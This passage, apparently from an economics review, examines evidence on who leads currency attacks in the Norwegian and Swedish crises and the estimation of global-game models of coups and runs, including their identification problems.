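| Norway 1998 | 0.341 (0.00) | −0.009 (0.98) |
| Sweden 1998 | −0.190 (0.39) | 0.350 (0.03) |

In all three attacks on the Norwegian krone, locals' trades predicted foreigners' trades and not the reverse. In 1992, for example, when locals sold an extra billion kroner in one week, foreigners sold about 208 million more in the next. In Sweden, foreigners' trades predicted locals' trades instead.

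A second set of regressions tested which group's trades were correlated with exchange rate movements at the height of each crisis. In Norway, the foreigners' trades were. Each billion kroner that they sold forward in the 1992 crisis was associated with a fall of about 0.7% in the krone. This fits the view that they joined late and sold heavily, but the estimates rest on only three or four crisis weeks per episode. In Sweden, neither group's trades had a significant effect.

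### Did interest rates decide who went first?

Bjønnes and colleagues attribute the difference between the countries to the cost of attacking early. Norway's central bank raised interest rates in 1992 and 1998, which made short positions in kroner expensive to hold. In 1997 it cut them, so anyone who bought kroner early gave up interest. Foreigners could save money by waiting, as the large trader does in the early-or-late model when early sales are expensive. Sweden's central bank targeted inflation instead of the exchange rate and kept interest rates unchanged in 1998, so foreigners gained nothing by waiting.

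The 1998 comparison is appealing because the same Russian default hit two similar neighbours at the same time. But it is only one comparison, and the pattern is less clear on a closer look at two of the episodes.

In 1992, foreigners were the first to visibly change their positions, when they began to sell kroner forward in early August. Locals did not start selling until November. Norwegian interest rates were still close to German ones in August, so the foreigners' early selling fits a large trader who sells some of his funds while it is cheap. It does not fit the paper's summary that foreigners moved last.

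In Sweden, locals rather than the central bank bought the kronor that foreigners were selling, so as a group they took the other side of the attack. The significant coefficient of 0.350 is weak evidence that Swedish locals followed the foreigners' lead. It comes from a test that pairs foreigners' immediate ("spot") trades with locals' forward trades, but according to the paper, locals typically speculate in the spot market.

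### What the order of trades leaves open

A Granger test can show that one group's trades help predict another's, but not that they cause them. Norwegian locals may have sold first because they knew more about Norway, because news reached them sooner, or because they expected foreigners to join later. In the last case, the foreigners would have helped cause the attack, although the test would show only that the locals' trades came first.

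Weekly figures also miss anything that happens within a week, such as the quick response in the two-period game. If a fund sold on Monday and the rest of the market followed on Tuesday, both sales would appear in the same week's figures, and the test could not show who had led.

A more basic problem is that foreigners are an imperfect stand-in for large traders. Later data from Swedish banks for 2001–04 show that foreign customers traded on average more than three times as much as local ones. The gap between the medians was smaller, with €0.5 billion for foreigners and €0.2 billion for locals. Traders in the Norwegian data were classified by address, so a large Norwegian investor counted as small and a minor foreign one as large. Bjønnes and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is not clear-cut.

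Even if every foreign investor had been bigger than every local one, a group of many foreign investors would not be equivalent to one large trader. Sákovics and Steiner's result implies that a large trader changes the critical state by being well informed, but small traders do not. We cannot tell from totals for foreigners as a group whether a few funds dominated the selling or hundreds of investors sold at once.

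### Estimating a global game

Another approach is to build the equilibrium into a statistical model and estimate its parameters. *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (Baker, Eltokhy and Guo, 2026) does this for coups. Its game is close to the currency game without a large player, with θ as the strength of the regime. Each participant gains b if the coup succeeds and loses 1 if it fails.

The data cover about 130 countries from 1950 to 2021. Of 10,764 country-years, 839 had a coup attempt, and 376 of these succeeded. In the model, an attempt occurs whenever b is positive. The frequency of attempts therefore identifies what makes a coup attractive, and their success rate helps to identify what makes a regime strong. Maximum likelihood estimation gives the effects of income, democracy and other country characteristics.

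In the simpler version, everyone's signals are almost exact. A participant needs a chance of success of at least 1/(1 + b), so the regime falls when

θ ≤ b/(1 + b).

This is the formula 1 − t from the market of small traders, with 1/(1 + b) in place of t. If b is 1.5, a participant needs a 40% chance of success to join, and regimes of strength up to 0.6 fall. Baker and colleagues can then estimate the model without knowing how many people joined each coup. But in this limit everybody joins a coup that succeeds and nobody joins one that fails, which doesn't fit the data, where more than half of the attempts failed.

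The fuller version treats σ, the noise in people's signals, as a free parameter. Identifying it requires data on the size of the attack as well as on success and failure, because different amounts of noise can produce the same success rates. If signals were nearly exact, a coup with wide support would hardly ever fail, so each such failure suggests that people misjudged the regime's strength.

The data contain no direct counts of participants. Baker and colleagues therefore assumed that fewer than 10% of potential participants joined coups described as conspiratorial, and more than 90% joined those described as popular:

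| Type of coup | Failed | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Conspiratorial | 198 | 0 |
| Neither | 254 | 305 |
| Popular | 11 | 71 |

Without country characteristics, the estimate of σ is about 1.02. The model has a single equilibrium for any σ up to about 2.51, so this estimate is consistent with the theory used to derive it. With country characteristics, the text gives a typical value of 1.75, but the printed coefficients imply a value close to 1 in the middle of the period.

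Both values are far from the precise-information limit. The model measures σ on a scale where regime strength has a standard deviation of 1, so a participant's private signal is at best about as informative as what everyone already knew. If that is right, prior beliefs matter a lot and the simple formula is a poor guide to coups.

The estimate is fragile, however. It rises when Baker and colleagues replace the 10% and 90% cut-offs with 5% and 95%. Since none of the 198 conspiratorial coups succeeded, they may have been labelled conspiratorial partly because they failed, and not just because they lacked support. The method also assumes that people play the unique equilibrium of a global game, so a good fit would not prove that they do.

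Field studies of runs are rare too. Baker and colleagues mention two. Schroth and others estimated a model of debt runs from the crisis in asset-backed commercial paper, a type of short-term debt. Cipriani and others used high-frequency payment data to identify bank runs and to separate weak fundamentals from failures of coordination. Such data could show the order of moves within a week, which the Norwegian and Swedish figures cannot.

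### What a test with a large trader would need

Adding a large trader to such a model would create new problems of identification. Suppose a researcher somehow learned that pegs fall for θ up to 0.72. In the precise-information limit, at least four different markets would produce this number:

| Large trader | His share of funds | Cost of attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.28 |
| Unseen, much better informed | 30% | 0.40 |
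| Seen, much worse informed | 30% | 0.40 |
| Unseen, much worse informed | 58% | 0.40 |

Interest rates and dealing costs would help estimate t, and records of individual positions would help estimate the large trader's share. But these data would not distinguish the second market from the third, because the large trader's size and the cost are the same in both.

The simultaneous-move and sequential-move games have different outcomes when the large trader stays out of an attack that he would normally have joined. Suppose the peg's strength is 0.6. If the small traders can't see what he does, they attack anyway, and their 70% of the funds is enough to break the peg. If they can see that he has stayed out, they don't attack, because without him they expect to break only pegs with a strength of up to 0.42. To tell the two games apart in the data, a researcher would therefore need cases in which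 a large trader stayed out for reasons unrelated to the peg.

Large traders probably choose to attack weak pegs, so a simple comparison of attacks with and without large traders would make them look more dangerous than they are. Similarly, Baker and colleagues found that regimes with more protection against coups appeared weaker, perhaps because weak regimes are the ones that seek protection.

The autumn of 1998 was almost a suitable case. Hedge funds lost heavily when Russia defaulted and again when the yen rose sharply, and they had to cut their positions in other markets. Corsetti, Pesenti and Roubini observe that pressure on currencies eased rapidly at about the same time. But Hong Kong had just bought shares on a huge scale, Malaysia had introduced capital controls, and South Africa had intervened against traders betting that its bonds would fall. Any of these measures could also have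 eased the pressure.
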